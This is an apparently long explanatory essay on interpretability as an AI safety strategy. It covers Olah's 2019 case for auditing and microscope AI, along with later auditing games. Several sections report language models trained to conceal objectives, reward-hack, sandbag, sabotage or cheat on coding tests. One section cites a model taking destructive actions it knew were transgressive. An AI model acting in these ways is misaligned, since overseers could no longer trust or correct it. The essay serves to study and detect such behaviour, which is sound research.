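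No single method helped people succeed more than half the time, and none worked in general for triggers that changed the style of the whole image. There was no compelling evidence that feature visualization with the 2017 Fourier coordinates helped. Pictures of the output neuron for the target class were among the better results when they were generated in a different way. Pictures of neurons inside the network were less useful. Casper and colleagues thought this was because several neurons usually recognize a trigger together, and because internal neurons also respond to much that is irrelevant.

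That explanation partly favours atlases, which show combinations of neurons for the same reason. But an atlas made from clean photographs would contain no smiley emojis, whereas feature visualization can in principle produce one from noise. The benchmark is also limited, since it covers only 12 flaws and uses multiple-choice questions. Networks also tend to learn planted triggers very strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find.

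*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that one entry in a later contest beat the previous record of 49%, and that two entries identified all four additional secret triggers. Both of these entries compared the flawed network with a clean one, which few real auditors would have. An entry closer to the 2017 method, which optimizes an image from its pixels, found three of the four. Its makers noted that ordinary features of the class tended to obscure the planted trigger. Triggers based on style remained hard to find.

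More recent work suggests that finding such flaws may not require looking inside the model. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) built a language-model agent that generates and edits images, feeds them to a vision model and studies only the scores. If its explanation of the scores fails on new images, it runs more experiments. The agent found the same kind of flaw as in the noodle example. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, relied on classrooms to recognize teachers, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to recognize pedestrians.

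Li and colleagues also tested the agent on 130 models with planted flaws, where it did better than similar agents that did not check their own conclusions. Each of these models combined an existing object detector with a second model that lowered the detector's score unless a condition was met, such as a bird being on a beach. No network had learned the flaw, so this benchmark cannot show whether looking inside would have helped. The agent also did worse when the flaw was unexpected, as with an apron detector that responded only to aprons worn by men. In five models where either of two features was enough to trigger a response, it found both only once, probably because it stopped after finding the first.

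Looking inside a network should work better than testing it from outside when a flaw is unexpected. An outside tester might well try noodles with a wok, but has little reason to try a baseball on a whale. That idea came from the atlas, where stitching like a baseball's appeared among the evidence for sharks.

Researchers are now trying to generate such ideas automatically. Chen, Li and Peng (2026), in *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, work with vision transformers, a newer kind of image network. They train a second model to break the network's activations into simpler concepts, then read from its weights how strongly each concept feeds into others. To find possible shortcuts, they compare the strength of these connections with how often the concepts occur together. On Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which the background is a misleading clue to the type of bird, they report an 11.0%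 improvement over earlier methods. That result measures how well they can remove a known shortcut, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

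## The 2019 case for understanding models as a safety strategy

Hubinger published *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* on November 1, 2019, eight months after the activation atlases came out. He wrote it so that others could try on his "Chris Olah hat", his term for thinking through a problem as Olah would. Olah replied in the comments that the post was "a pretty accurate description" of his views at the time. He added that whatever seemed new in it to alignment researchers came from a wider community around Distill, and that not everyone in that community would agree with him, especially about safety and strategy. The post is therefore good evidence of what Olah believed in 2019, but not of what his co-authors hoped to achieve by visualizing neurons.

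Olah described four ways in which understanding models could make advanced AI safer. In his order of importance, they were:

1. auditing, a search of a trained model for flaws, ideally before deployment;
2. deliberate design, which means building models from an understanding of why they work;
3. process feedback, the 2018 proposal to train models on judgments of how they reach their answers; and
4. microscope AI, a model that people use by reading the knowledge inside it, without letting it act.

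### A second chance before deployment

Olah compared auditing to a mulligan, a golfer's free second attempt at a bad shot. Developers train a model, examine it with every interpretability tool they have, and deploy it only if it seems to have learned the right thing. If it has learned a dangerous proxy, a goal that matched the intended one in training but differs elsewhere, they throw the model out and try again.

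The value of a second attempt depends on how often training goes wrong as well as on the audit. Let $p$ be the share of training runs that produce a bad model, $c$ the share of bad models that the audit catches, and $f$ the share of good models that it rejects by mistake. If the developers retrain until a model passes, the chance that they deploy a bad one is

$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)}$$

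Auditing works best when training usually succeeds. Suppose an audit catches 90% of bad models and rejects 10% of good ones. If one training run in five goes wrong, the audit reduces the risk of accepting a bad model from 20% to just under 3%. If nine runs in ten go wrong, it only reduces the risk from 90% to 50%.

The formula uses a single value for $c$, but $c$ may differ greatly between kinds of flaws. An audit that catches nine in ten bad models might miss only one kind of flaw, and then every bad model that passes would have that flaw. Hubinger wrote that the second chance helps with ordinary failures as long as the AI is not actively trying to deceive the tools. If it is, $c$ could be close to zero.

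Olah hoped that developers would audit models continuously as they built more and more capable systems, to find problems early rather than just before deployment. OpenAI's Clarity team was also working on "model diffing", a way to compare two models by the concepts they use. It would have shown what a new round of training had changed, which activation atlases could not do.

### Dogs, cats and rifles

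The Clarity team wanted an audit to catch problems without having to "get lucky". To measure progress, they played what they called the auditing game. One researcher modifies a network, for example so that it labels any image containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. A second researcher receives only the modified network and must use interpretability tools to work out exactly what changed, without looking at any images the network gets wrong.

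The ban on looking at errors makes the game resemble a real audit, because nobody has seen the most important failures before deployment. An auditor might examine the evidence for "rifle", expecting barrels and stocks, and find fur and whiskers. But neither a dog nor a cat triggers the label alone, so a tool that measures the effect of one detector at a time might not reveal anything odd.

Olah hoped that auditors who could reliably beat an opponent in the game would also be able to catch alignment problems. That is a big leap, because the opponent in the game is a colleague who chose the flaw, and the network itself has no incentive to hide it. Daniel Filan, an alignment researcher who reviewed the post about a year later, wanted to know how successful the auditors had been.

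### Later games, with language models

Casper and others benchmarked searches for planted flaws in image networks and found mixed results. Since 2025, the largest auditing games have used language models. Auditors can question the model as well as look inside it, so the games also test whether looking inside adds anything to ordinary testing.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model. Three of four human teams discovered it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

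People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) therefore replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which played the same game many times. A single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. In one run, the agent looked inside the model, suspected that the model recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by talking to it. These results support Olah's hopes for auditing, but Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agents, which may have inflated their scores.

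Auditors lost a game led by the UK AI Security Institute, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models were "sandbagging", or concealing what they could do on some tests. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. They were then allowed to train the models and given another 80 hours, and they classified two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance.

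In this game, probes of the models' activations worked better than reading transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but raised false alarms about harmless models that the opposing team had given odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors. The auditors also had trouble interpreting, calibrating and validating the probes' results, which made the results hard to trust. The game shows that a determined opponent can defeat competent auditors, but with only ten models, including a practice round, and one team of auditors, it cannot show how often such audits fail.

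An audit in January 2026 succeeded using only the models' behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of an Anthropic model to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated agent held about 2,100 conversations with the models. Bowman then read its reports and some of the transcripts, and correctly sorted all five models within two hours. The agent's own summaries and scores had exposed only one of the saboteurs. The developers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, which made them easier to catch. The result supports auditing before deployment, but it is not evidence for interpretability.

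*AuditBench* allows a direct comparison of the two approaches. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 language models to have one hidden behaviour each, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to confess it. They covered 14 behaviours, with four models for each, trained in different ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, succeeding if any guess was right.

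The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its runs with only a chat interface. The best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied prompts for the target, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining a model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the milder training against confessing. On models with the tougher training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with these tools than with chat alone.

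Part of the agent's difficulty was turning clues into guesses. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into simpler features, revealed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. It did better with a model that opposed AI regulation, where features related to AI governance helped it succeed in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with two of the tools that only prompt the model.

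In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) also found that an AI auditor was consistently better at guessing a model's secret when it could read the model's internals, but that clever prompting helped more.

These results support a weaker version of Olah's top benefit. Audits can find hidden flaws, and interpretability sometimes helps, but it has not been the most useful tool when auditors could also question the model. The comparison may understate interpretability's value, because less capable agents could be worse at interpreting noisy internal evidence than at reading plain text. Sheshadri and colleagues expected that better agents might narrow the gap. The comparison may also overstate its value, since narrow training of the kind they used can leave unusually clear traces inside a model.

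### Looking inside new models before release

Anthropic's 2026 system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of its new models, report inspections of the models' internals. In the February card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had "experimented with" three such methods in its alignment assessment: sparse autoencoders; attribution graphs, which trace how internal features contribute to an output; and activation oracles, which are models that describe another model's activations in words.

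The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a use closer to Olah's continuous audit. According to the online summary *Section 4b*, an automated system sampled transcripts during training and flagged those with unusually active features for concepts such as deception or reward hacking. It then grouped these transcripts and filtered them for worrying behaviour.

In June, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Mythos 5 that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive. Someone who saw only the actions might have attributed them to carelessness, so this is the kind of information Olah hoped audits would provide. Unlike the players of an auditing game, Anthropic has no list of its models' flaws to check its findings against, so it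 cannot tell from them how many problems the tools missed.

### Bridges and bits

According to Hubinger, Olah's case for deliberate design started from a complaint that researchers improved models by trying many techniques on a benchmark and keeping whatever raised the score. People who know why a system works are better able to improve it, predict when it will fail and prevent the failure.

Olah also expected attitudes to change, and he compared models to bridges. People who had only ever seen bridges that were unprincipled piles of wood might not realize what there was to worry about in building a bigger one. After seeing an engineer analyse a bridge's structure, they would notice when nobody had done this. Similarly, once it was normal to understand part of a model, the rest might start to look alarming. This is one of the less demanding parts of the case because it does not require complete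 understanding. Anthropic's system cards could be an early sign of such a norm, but they are only one company's practice.

In the comments, Olah also gave a reason why understanding models might lead to better designs. A typical machine-learning experiment, he wrote, gives the researcher one or two bits of feedback, because it shows only whether the model's error went up or down. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question.) Finding the best of 1,024 candidate designs takes at least 10 such answers, since each can at best halve the number of candidates left. If each experiment gave 5 bits, two experiments could in principle be enough. Olah thought understanding the resulting model could provide "orders of magnitude" more meaningful feedback than the error alone.

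His example came from InceptionV1, where a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature and geometry all form in one place in the network. This suggests that adding neurons there might help a network handle curved surfaces better.

But Olah immediately added that while his team studied the network and arrived at this one suggestion, someone else had added layers at random, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results. Richer feedback loses its advantage if it takes too long to obtain. If a training run takes a day and understanding its result takes a month, a researcher can run ten experiments in ten days without stopping to understand them, but needs about two months to run and understand two. Olah also considered neural architecture search, an automated method in which a program tries out network designs, a formidable competitor to this approach.

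### Would understanding speed up AI?

One objection to interpretability is that understanding why models work could help people build more powerful ones, leaving less time to make them safe. Hubinger raised this objection himself and conceded that interpretability probably does speed up AI development. Olah agreed that this was partly bad, but was willing to bet that the good outweighed it.

His argument was that the harm and the benefit arrive together. If deliberate design can beat automated trial and error, progress gets faster, but the field also adopts a way of working that makes alignment easier. If it cannot, neither happens, and auditing is still useful. In symbols, let $q$ be the probability that deliberate design wins, $B$ the benefit to alignment if it does, $C$ the cost of faster progress, and $A$ the value of auditing and the other uses. The expected value of the research is

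$$V = A + q(B - C)$$

The sign of the second term does not depend on $q$, so people can decide whether to hope for deliberate design without predicting whether it will win. Olah expected $B$ to be larger than $C$, but the argument does not show this, and the post gives little reason for it beyond the general advantages of understanding what one builds.

A commenter who writes as Raemon called the argument clever and was wary of it for that reason. Raemon's worry was that partial understanding might be worse than none. Perhaps opaque methods can never produce general intelligence, while moderately well-understood designs can, without being reliable enough to align. Then the cost would arrive without the benefit. If this has probability $r$, the formula becomes

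$$V = A + q(B - C) - rC$$

With $B = 3$, $C = 2$ and $q = 0.2$, deliberate design is worth 0.2 in Olah's version. A 10% chance of Raemon's scenario is enough to cancel that value.

Hubinger thought the scenario unlikely because evolution had produced general intelligence by blind search and opaque methods were already proving powerful. He thought there were many possible ways to build AGI, some easier to align than others, and argued that interpretability makes more of the easier ones available. If the fastest way becomes a safer one, even people who ignore safety will take it. This is a good answer to the claim that understanding makes systems more dangerous, but it barely addresses the loss of time, which could matter for everything else that has to be ready before AGI arrives.

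Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, rejected Raemon's framing of the question. He argued that in nearly every branch of science and engineering, people make useful things that do what they want by understanding how the parts work and combining them deliberately. The direct effect of understanding AI better would therefore be that people build systems that do what they want. Shah gave much less weight to indirect effects such as Raemon's scenario, which needs extra assumptions about where the dangerous zone lies. He also thought the scenario had strange implications, because if people must pass through a stage where they can build capable systems but not safe ones, the best plan might be to race through it or to do the research in secret.

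Shah admitted that his view would not be very accurate if AI improved in a sudden jump. Engineers usually learn from failures they survive, and a jump might not allow that. Raemon still gave moderate probability to the idea that some understanding is more dangerous than none. Ben Pace, who also commented on the post, argued that a little more transparency does not necessarily make a system a little more secure, and noted how hard it is to secure software not designed for security.

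Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, separated two kinds of understanding that the discussion had mixed together. One is understanding the weights and activations of a particular trained model, for instance why InceptionV1 mistakes a whale with a baseball for a shark. The other is understanding why an architecture or training method works well, for instance why 22 layers do better than 10. Byrnes thought the first was great for safety, while the second helped capabilities a lot and safety not much. He expected the field to work out the principles of good design without encouragement, and wanted people like Olah to prioritize studying trained models.

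On this distinction, auditing escapes most of the objection, because an auditor only has to understand the model being audited. The objection still applies to deliberate design, which aims to use an understanding of one model to design a better one. Olah replied that many people expect studying trained models to lead to better designs by giving researchers richer feedback. He had also asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and almost all wanted concrete steps for improving their models. He concluded that the field would grow much faster once it could offer such steps, "but that's also the point at which it helps capabilities."

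In 2019, Olah thought interpretability was still some way from accelerating capabilities. He expected it to bring significant benefits first, because deliberate design was so far behind trial and error. His best example of interpretability improving models was an earlier Distill article on the checkerboard patterns that image generators leave in their pictures, and that work had helped get models to do what people intended more than it had improved benchmark scores. He wrote that he would have been "a bit more cautious" about the argument if interpretability had already seemed to be accelerating capabilities.

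## Microscope AI: its origins and early reception

In microscope AI, Olah's fourth idea, people train a model to predict a large body of data, use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and act on that knowledge themselves instead of deploying the model. His other three ideas, auditing, deliberate design and process feedback, all assume that people will deploy AI systems and want them to be safe.

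### Agents, oracles and microscopes

Suppose a hospital wants to treat a disease better. An AI agent would order tests and adjust patients' doses. An oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would recommend a dose, and a doctor would decide whether to trust it. With microscope AI, researchers would train a model to predict from past records which patients recover, look inside it, and perhaps find that it combines two blood measurements that nobody had connected. They would then test the connection in a trial and would not need the model's predictions for anything else.

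Hubinger reported in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* that Olah liked to use Google Translate to explain the difference between an oracle and a microscope. People use Google Translate as an oracle when they enter a sentence and get back a translation. A microscope would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the network. A linguist might use it to study how the network separates two senses of a word, without translating anything. The same trained network could serve both purposes, so a microscope is partly a way of using a model rather than a kind of model.

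### A telescope for data

The idea behind microscope AI is older than the name. In January 2015, five months before DeepDream, Olah published *Visualizing Representations*, a blog post based mostly on his work as an intern at Google. He compared a neural network to a telescope, which turns the sky into something people can see. People learn a little about the telescope by looking through it, he wrote, but "the really remarkable thing is what one learns about the stars". In the same way, a network turns data into a form that is easier to understand.

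His main example was a map of Wikipedia. Researchers at Google had trained a network to predict which words appear in each article. The network represented each article as a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar articles. Olah used t-SNE to lay out a random subset of the articles on a flat map, and found that a large fraction fell into a few regions (sports, music, films, species and science). The size of the sports region surprised him until he realized that athletes, teams, stadiums, seasons and tournaments often have their own articles. He had discovered something about Wikipedia by examining what the network had learned.

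Visualizing a network sometimes reveals more about the network than about its data. When Olah made a similar map of sentences from a translation network, the sentences clustered mostly by their first word. This reflected how the network represented them at one stage of processing, and it revealed little about English.

Word vectors, the lists of numbers that language networks assign to words, gave him another way to read a network. Subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" gives a direction, and a person can score any other word $w$ by how far it lies in that direction:

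$$s(w) = v(w)\cdot\big(v(\text{man})-v(\text{woman})\big)$$

In word vectors trained on Wikipedia, Olah found military, leadership and sports words at the masculine end, and words about reproduction, romance and healthcare at the feminine end. He hoped sociologists could use this technique, but he stressed that the results reflected culture and depended on the text and the model. The score measures how people write about men and women, which may differ greatly from what men and women are like.

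### A tool for making letters bolder

Carter and Nielsen developed a related idea in their Distill essay *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (2017). They wanted people to explore what models had learned and make it part of their own thinking, as earlier generations had done with maps and algebra. They objected to the common view of AI as an oracle to which people outsource their thinking.

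Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. It used a network trained on more than 50,000 fonts, which could produce a character's 4,096 pixels from a code of just 40 numbers. To build a control for boldness, a designer picks some bold fonts and some regular ones. If $\bar z_{\text{bold}}$ and $\bar z_{\text{regular}}$ are the average codes of the two groups and $z$ is the code of a new font, the tool computes

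$$z' = z + \alpha\,(\bar z_{\text{bold}} - \bar z_{\text{regular}})$$

and turns $z'$ back into pixels. The number $\alpha$ sets how bold the result is.

To make a capital "A" bolder, the tool lowers the crossbar and thickens the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones. This keeps the letter legible, because simply thickening every stroke would soon fill in the hole. Many professional designers do the same, and the network had learned the rule from their fonts. But the rule was only implicit in the network, and people had to recognize it from the letters it produced. Carter and Nielsen would have preferred a model that could identify such principles and show them explicitly, which they thought was a long way off.

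They also asked whether someone could discover cubism by exploring a model trained only on earlier paintings. They wrote that no model of 2017 could have made that possible, but they considered it a worthwhile goal. Microscope AI depends on the same hope that a model may learn something no person knows.

Neither essay presents this as a way to make AI safe. Olah wanted to extend human thought to data that people cannot otherwise grasp, and Carter and Nielsen's long-term test was whether creators would widely use the tools. Carter and Nielsen came closest to discussing safety in a remark about models for editing faces. In some, adding a smile also made a face look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training data. They wrote that finding such biases required careful audits, and that nobody yet knew how to make sure an audit found them all.

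In a comment on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah said that Carter and Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea, and that the term "microscope AI" came from Nick Cammarata, a colleague at OpenAI.

### Would a microscope be safe?

Olah had noticed that people in AI safety often talked about avoiding a race to the bottom but seemed to have accepted that someone had to build agents. A system that takes no actions, such as an oracle that only answers questions, cannot do harm by acting, but it can still do harm through its answers if it has learned to be persuasive rather than accurate.

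The commenter Gurkenglas explained why a microscope might avoid this problem. An oracle needs some incentive to give useful answers, whereas "microscopes cannot help but understand". A model needs an accurate picture of the world to achieve almost any goal, so people could extract that picture even from a model with bad goals. Olah called this description eloquent and said it matched his own reasons.

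Another commenter, Ofer, was not convinced by the contrast. People have to train a microscope too, and this also pushes the model towards useful answers, for instance about which word comes next in a text. A microscope differs in how people use it after training. Ofer concluded that people should train microscopes only by safe methods, and should not assume they can safely train arbitrarily capable models as long as they only look inside them. This is hard to dispute, because a model could become dangerous during training, before anyone examines it.

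Olah answered in part that how a system is trained also matters. He believed that agents trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, raise a much wider range of accident concerns than models trained on fixed data. But an oracle trained on fixed data would have the same advantage.

Steven Byrnes thought the important safety feature of a microscope AI was that it does not model the effects of its own outputs, and so cannot choose an output to manipulate its reader. An agent can never have this feature, since a robot, for example, cannot vacuum a floor without predicting what its motors will do. An oracle might or might not have it. Byrnes thought people should secure it by building the interface themselves, separately from training. In the hospital example, training would directly shape an oracle's recommendations but would not reward the model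 for how its internals looked to the researchers.

Byrnes still considered it an open question whether such a model could be trained safely. He had once half-jokingly suggested burying the computer in an underground bunker, training the model on encrypted data, and cutting the power before digging it out. Even then, he wrote, an ambitious model with bad goals might have left traps on its hard drive for whoever inspected it.

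Gurkenglas proposed giving the model almost no information about the universe. It could learn to play an abstract game such as Nomic, in which players change the rules as they go, and any attack it devised could not be tailored to humans. Byrnes replied that this might be safer but would make the model far less useful, since it would have no information about, for instance, the cause of Alzheimer's disease. The most useful microscopes would learn about biology and people, knowledge a model would also need to manipulate its users.

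The interface could also bring back some of the danger. Byrnes hoped it would show causes as well as features, and perhaps let people search for ways to get a result they wanted. Hubinger replied that the Clarity team was working on tools of this kind. A program that searches for ways to achieve a goal does much of an agent's work, and under Hubinger's description of microscope AI, people could act on its insights "in some automated way". Automating more of that work reduces the protection people get from the model's inability to act.

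### Why agents would probably win

Olah thought microscope AI was unlikely to be competitive, and mostly bet on his other three ideas. He cited and largely agreed with Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that tool AIs, which compute things but leave every action to people, will be less efficient, less valuable and less intelligent than agents.

The system is less efficient because a person has to approve every action, which slows it down. The claim about intelligence depends on Gwern's view that all problems are reinforcement-learning problems. Choosing which data to collect, or how long to work on a question, is an action that can have better or worse results. A system that learns to make these choices well should therefore learn more than one that can only process what people give it.

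Another disadvantage of microscope AI is that its user has to work out an answer from the model's internals instead of being given one, as with a tool AI.

Olah had not entirely given up hope, because people don't have to build agents and the field's priorities might still change. Hubinger added that with very good interpretability tools, a coalition far ahead of its rivals might be able to rely on microscopes for quite some time, perhaps long enough to learn how to align agents. In that case microscope AI would delay the need for agents, but only the leader could use it this way.

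Hubinger included microscope AI among the proposals in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). He assessed proposals partly by whether the process of producing the AI can compete with other approaches and whether the finished system can do what people want advanced AI to do. The process of producing a microscope might be competitive, since training a large predictive model need not cost more than training an agent. The finished system probably would not be, because people also want AI to write software and operate machines, and a microscope can at best help them do these things themselves.

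The overview also considers inner alignment, roughly whether a trained model pursues the objective its developers trained it on. For a microscope, this is close to Ofer's worry, because a model trained only to predict could still develop other aims.

### The missing lesson from Go

Microscope AI, even if safe, is useful only if people can learn from it. Ofer asked Olah about AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which played better than any human. Olah speculated that it had concepts human players lacked and hoped that people could understand them with effort. He said that even ordinary image classifiers had taught him a lot about telling dog breeds apart.

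In his later review of the 2019 post, Daniel Filan was "less convinced" by microscope AI than by Olah's other ideas because, as far as he knew, nobody had learned anything new about Go from the internals of Go programs, despite some research on visualizing them. Players had had open-source programs stronger than AlphaGo for a couple of years. The programs had changed which corner sequences players considered good, and players used the programs' recommended moves and estimated chances of winning to review their games. Mathematicians have a satisfactory theory of the late endgame, which makes it unusually easy to check whether a program has learned that theory, but Filan did not know of anyone who had found out.

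Go players had learned a lot from these programs by using them as oracles. Filan acknowledged that the lack of results from inside the networks might only mean that few people had tried, and asked for more academic research on extracting knowledge from models.

### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

Some of that research studied AlphaZero, another DeepMind program, which learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found many close matches between human chess concepts and the network's internal representations, although it had never seen a human game. This showed that people could recognize some of what the network had learned, but microscope AI also has to reveal things they do not already know.

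Players had already picked up ideas from AlphaZero's games, such as advancing pawns at the edges of the board. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked inside the network for ideas that players had missed. They published fuller results in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one, and looked for a pattern of activations that was stronger in the preferred line. If $z_t^+$ and $z_t^-$ are the activations after $t$ moves along the better and worse lines, the concept is the vector $v$ that solves

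$$\min_v \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v\cdot z_t^+ \ge v\cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t$$

Here $\|v\|_1$ is the sum of the sizes of the entries in $v$. Keeping it small leaves most entries at zero, so each concept involves few neurons. (Taken literally, the formula allows $v$ to be zero everywhere, so a working version needs something to rule that out.)

Most of the vectors Schut and colleagues found were useless or familiar. To filter them, they tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving it. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games described a concept better than patterns from human games did, which removed 27.1% of the rest and left fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

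Four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

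Together they went from 25% to 47%. Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to reach the same square, first using the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king. Strong players know many moves like this, but here the weakness made a later queen sacrifice work. Without it, the sacrifice would have lost the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles at first and two of four afterwards.

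This is the best evidence so far that looking inside a model can help experts learn something new, but it is limited. Schut and colleagues called the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants. They acknowledged that the grandmasters might simply have learned to look for stranger moves, though they thought this less likely with such experienced players. The study had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied other AlphaZero positions. The researchers made that comparison only with the AI student, which learned a concept faster from examples of that concept than from random positions.

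The researchers used interpretability tools to select the lessons, but the grandmasters studied AlphaZero's recommended moves, so they still relied on its outputs and did not look inside it themselves. The researchers tried to describe the concepts in words and admitted that their explanations might not capture them fully. People can check a strange chess idea by playing it out, but a doctor could not safely check an unexplained treatment by trying it. The experiment also has little bearing on whether microscope AIs are safe to train, since AlphaZero learned by reinforcement learning and its knowledge was confined to a board game.

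### Reading models of cells and planets

Scientists have since tried to interpret models trained on biological and physical data. Their purpose is usually closer to that of the 2015 and 2017 essays than to Olah's safety argument. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of mechanistic interpretability for safety, lists learning from models as one of the reasons to study them "beyond safety applications".

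*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) describes mixed results. In models of proteins, sparse autoencoders have recovered features for well-established concepts, such as the sites where other molecules bind. This is a useful check on the method, but not a new discovery. In models of single cells, one study found circuits that reflected which genes tend to be active together rather than which genes control which. If gene C switches on both A and B, a model may link A to B, and a researcher who believed the link might waste years on a drug that blocks A to affect B.

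The planetary example is more damaging. Vafa and colleagues trained models on the orbits of planets. The models predicted the planets' paths accurately but consistently failed to learn Newton's mechanics. Gurkenglas had argued that a microscope cannot help but understand, but these models lacked the understanding a physicist would want. Better interpretability tools could not have recovered Newton's mechanics from models that had not learned it.

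Posner and colleagues conclude that interpretability explains "the *model*, not the *world*", and that developers have to encourage explanatory knowledge during training. They are arguing for a type of model they propose themselves. A few failures are enough to show that a model's accurate predictions don't prove it contains an explanation worth extracting, but they cannot show that ordinary predictive training never produces explanatory knowledge.

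A more encouraging result comes from scGPT, one of the single-cell models that Posner and colleagues discuss. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) describes an algorithm for blood-cell development extracted from the model, and presents it as probably the first competitive algorithm obtained from a foundation model (a large, general-purpose model) through mechanistic interpretability. This does not contradict the finding about gene control, because a model could learn the order in which blood cells develop without learning which genes drive the process. Still, blood formation is well studied, so the result is better evidence that people can extract something usable from a model than that they can extract something new.

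*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) recommends treating any mechanism found in a model as a hypothesis about the world and testing its predictions with new data or experiments. These tests should be independent of the interpretability analysis and, where possible, of the model. The trial in the hospital example is such a test. It protects patients if the model has learned a false connection, but it also adds to the delay that makes microscopes uncompetitive with agents.

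## Why some alignment researchers doubted that visualizing image classifiers would help

Filan's doubt about Go programs concerned only one of Olah's four ideas, but other doubts applied to all four, because each depends on people understanding a powerful model well enough, and early enough, to act on what they learn.

Few alignment researchers discussed the question in detail. Shah's survey, *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review*, barely touched on interpretability because he had not been following it. Much of the debate took place in the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and in a post that grew out of them. The critics were often sympathetic. Filan raised some of the most serious technical objections, but he had nominated *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* for a retrospective review because he thought the AI safety community underrated this way of thinking.

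### "Models with X"

Olah said people acknowledged his progress on vision models but told him that "models with X are different and your approach won't work". X could be planning, language, reinforcement learning, recurrence (where a network feeds its earlier state back into later steps) or size.

There are good reasons to take this doubt seriously. InceptionV1 takes a picture as input, so a person can look at an optimized input. The network also processes each photograph once and keeps no memory of it. A warehouse robot that plans its own movements might have a neuron that fires when a person is nearby. A feature visualization might show a human figure very clearly, but it would not show whether the robot uses this information to avoid people or to wait until they have left.

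Olah called the concern pretty reasonable, though more so for some kinds of model than for others, and accepted that his line of work might stop making progress and not help with more powerful systems. But he offered "a small consideration in the other direction". He thought that nobody in 2013 had expected this much progress on vision models, and that many people had considered it impossible to really understand them. If critics responded to each success by naming a harder kind of model, they risked changing the standard for success each time it was met.

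A doubter's earlier beliefs determine how much the progress on vision should reassure her. Suppose that in 2013 she gave a 10% chance that people could understand every kind of network, a 20% chance that they could understand only vision networks, and a 70% chance that they could understand neither. If she now counts vision as a success, she can rule out the last possibility, and her estimate of the chance that people can understand planning systems rises from 10% to 33%. Olah is right that she should become more optimistic, but she can still reasonably expect the method to fail on planning systems.

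Buck Shlegeris, who then worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI risk, took a similar view of a related problem. On the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019*, he discussed making image classifiers robust to adversarial examples. He thought researchers should probably start there, but would probably still fail at the harder problem of ensuring that a system learns the right goals. If they had not made even image classifiers robust within about ten years, he would be "super pessimistic" about the harder problem. Although he was talking about robustness, the same reasoning suggests that failing to understand InceptionV1 through visualization would have been very bad news for harder cases, while success shows only that the easier case is possible.

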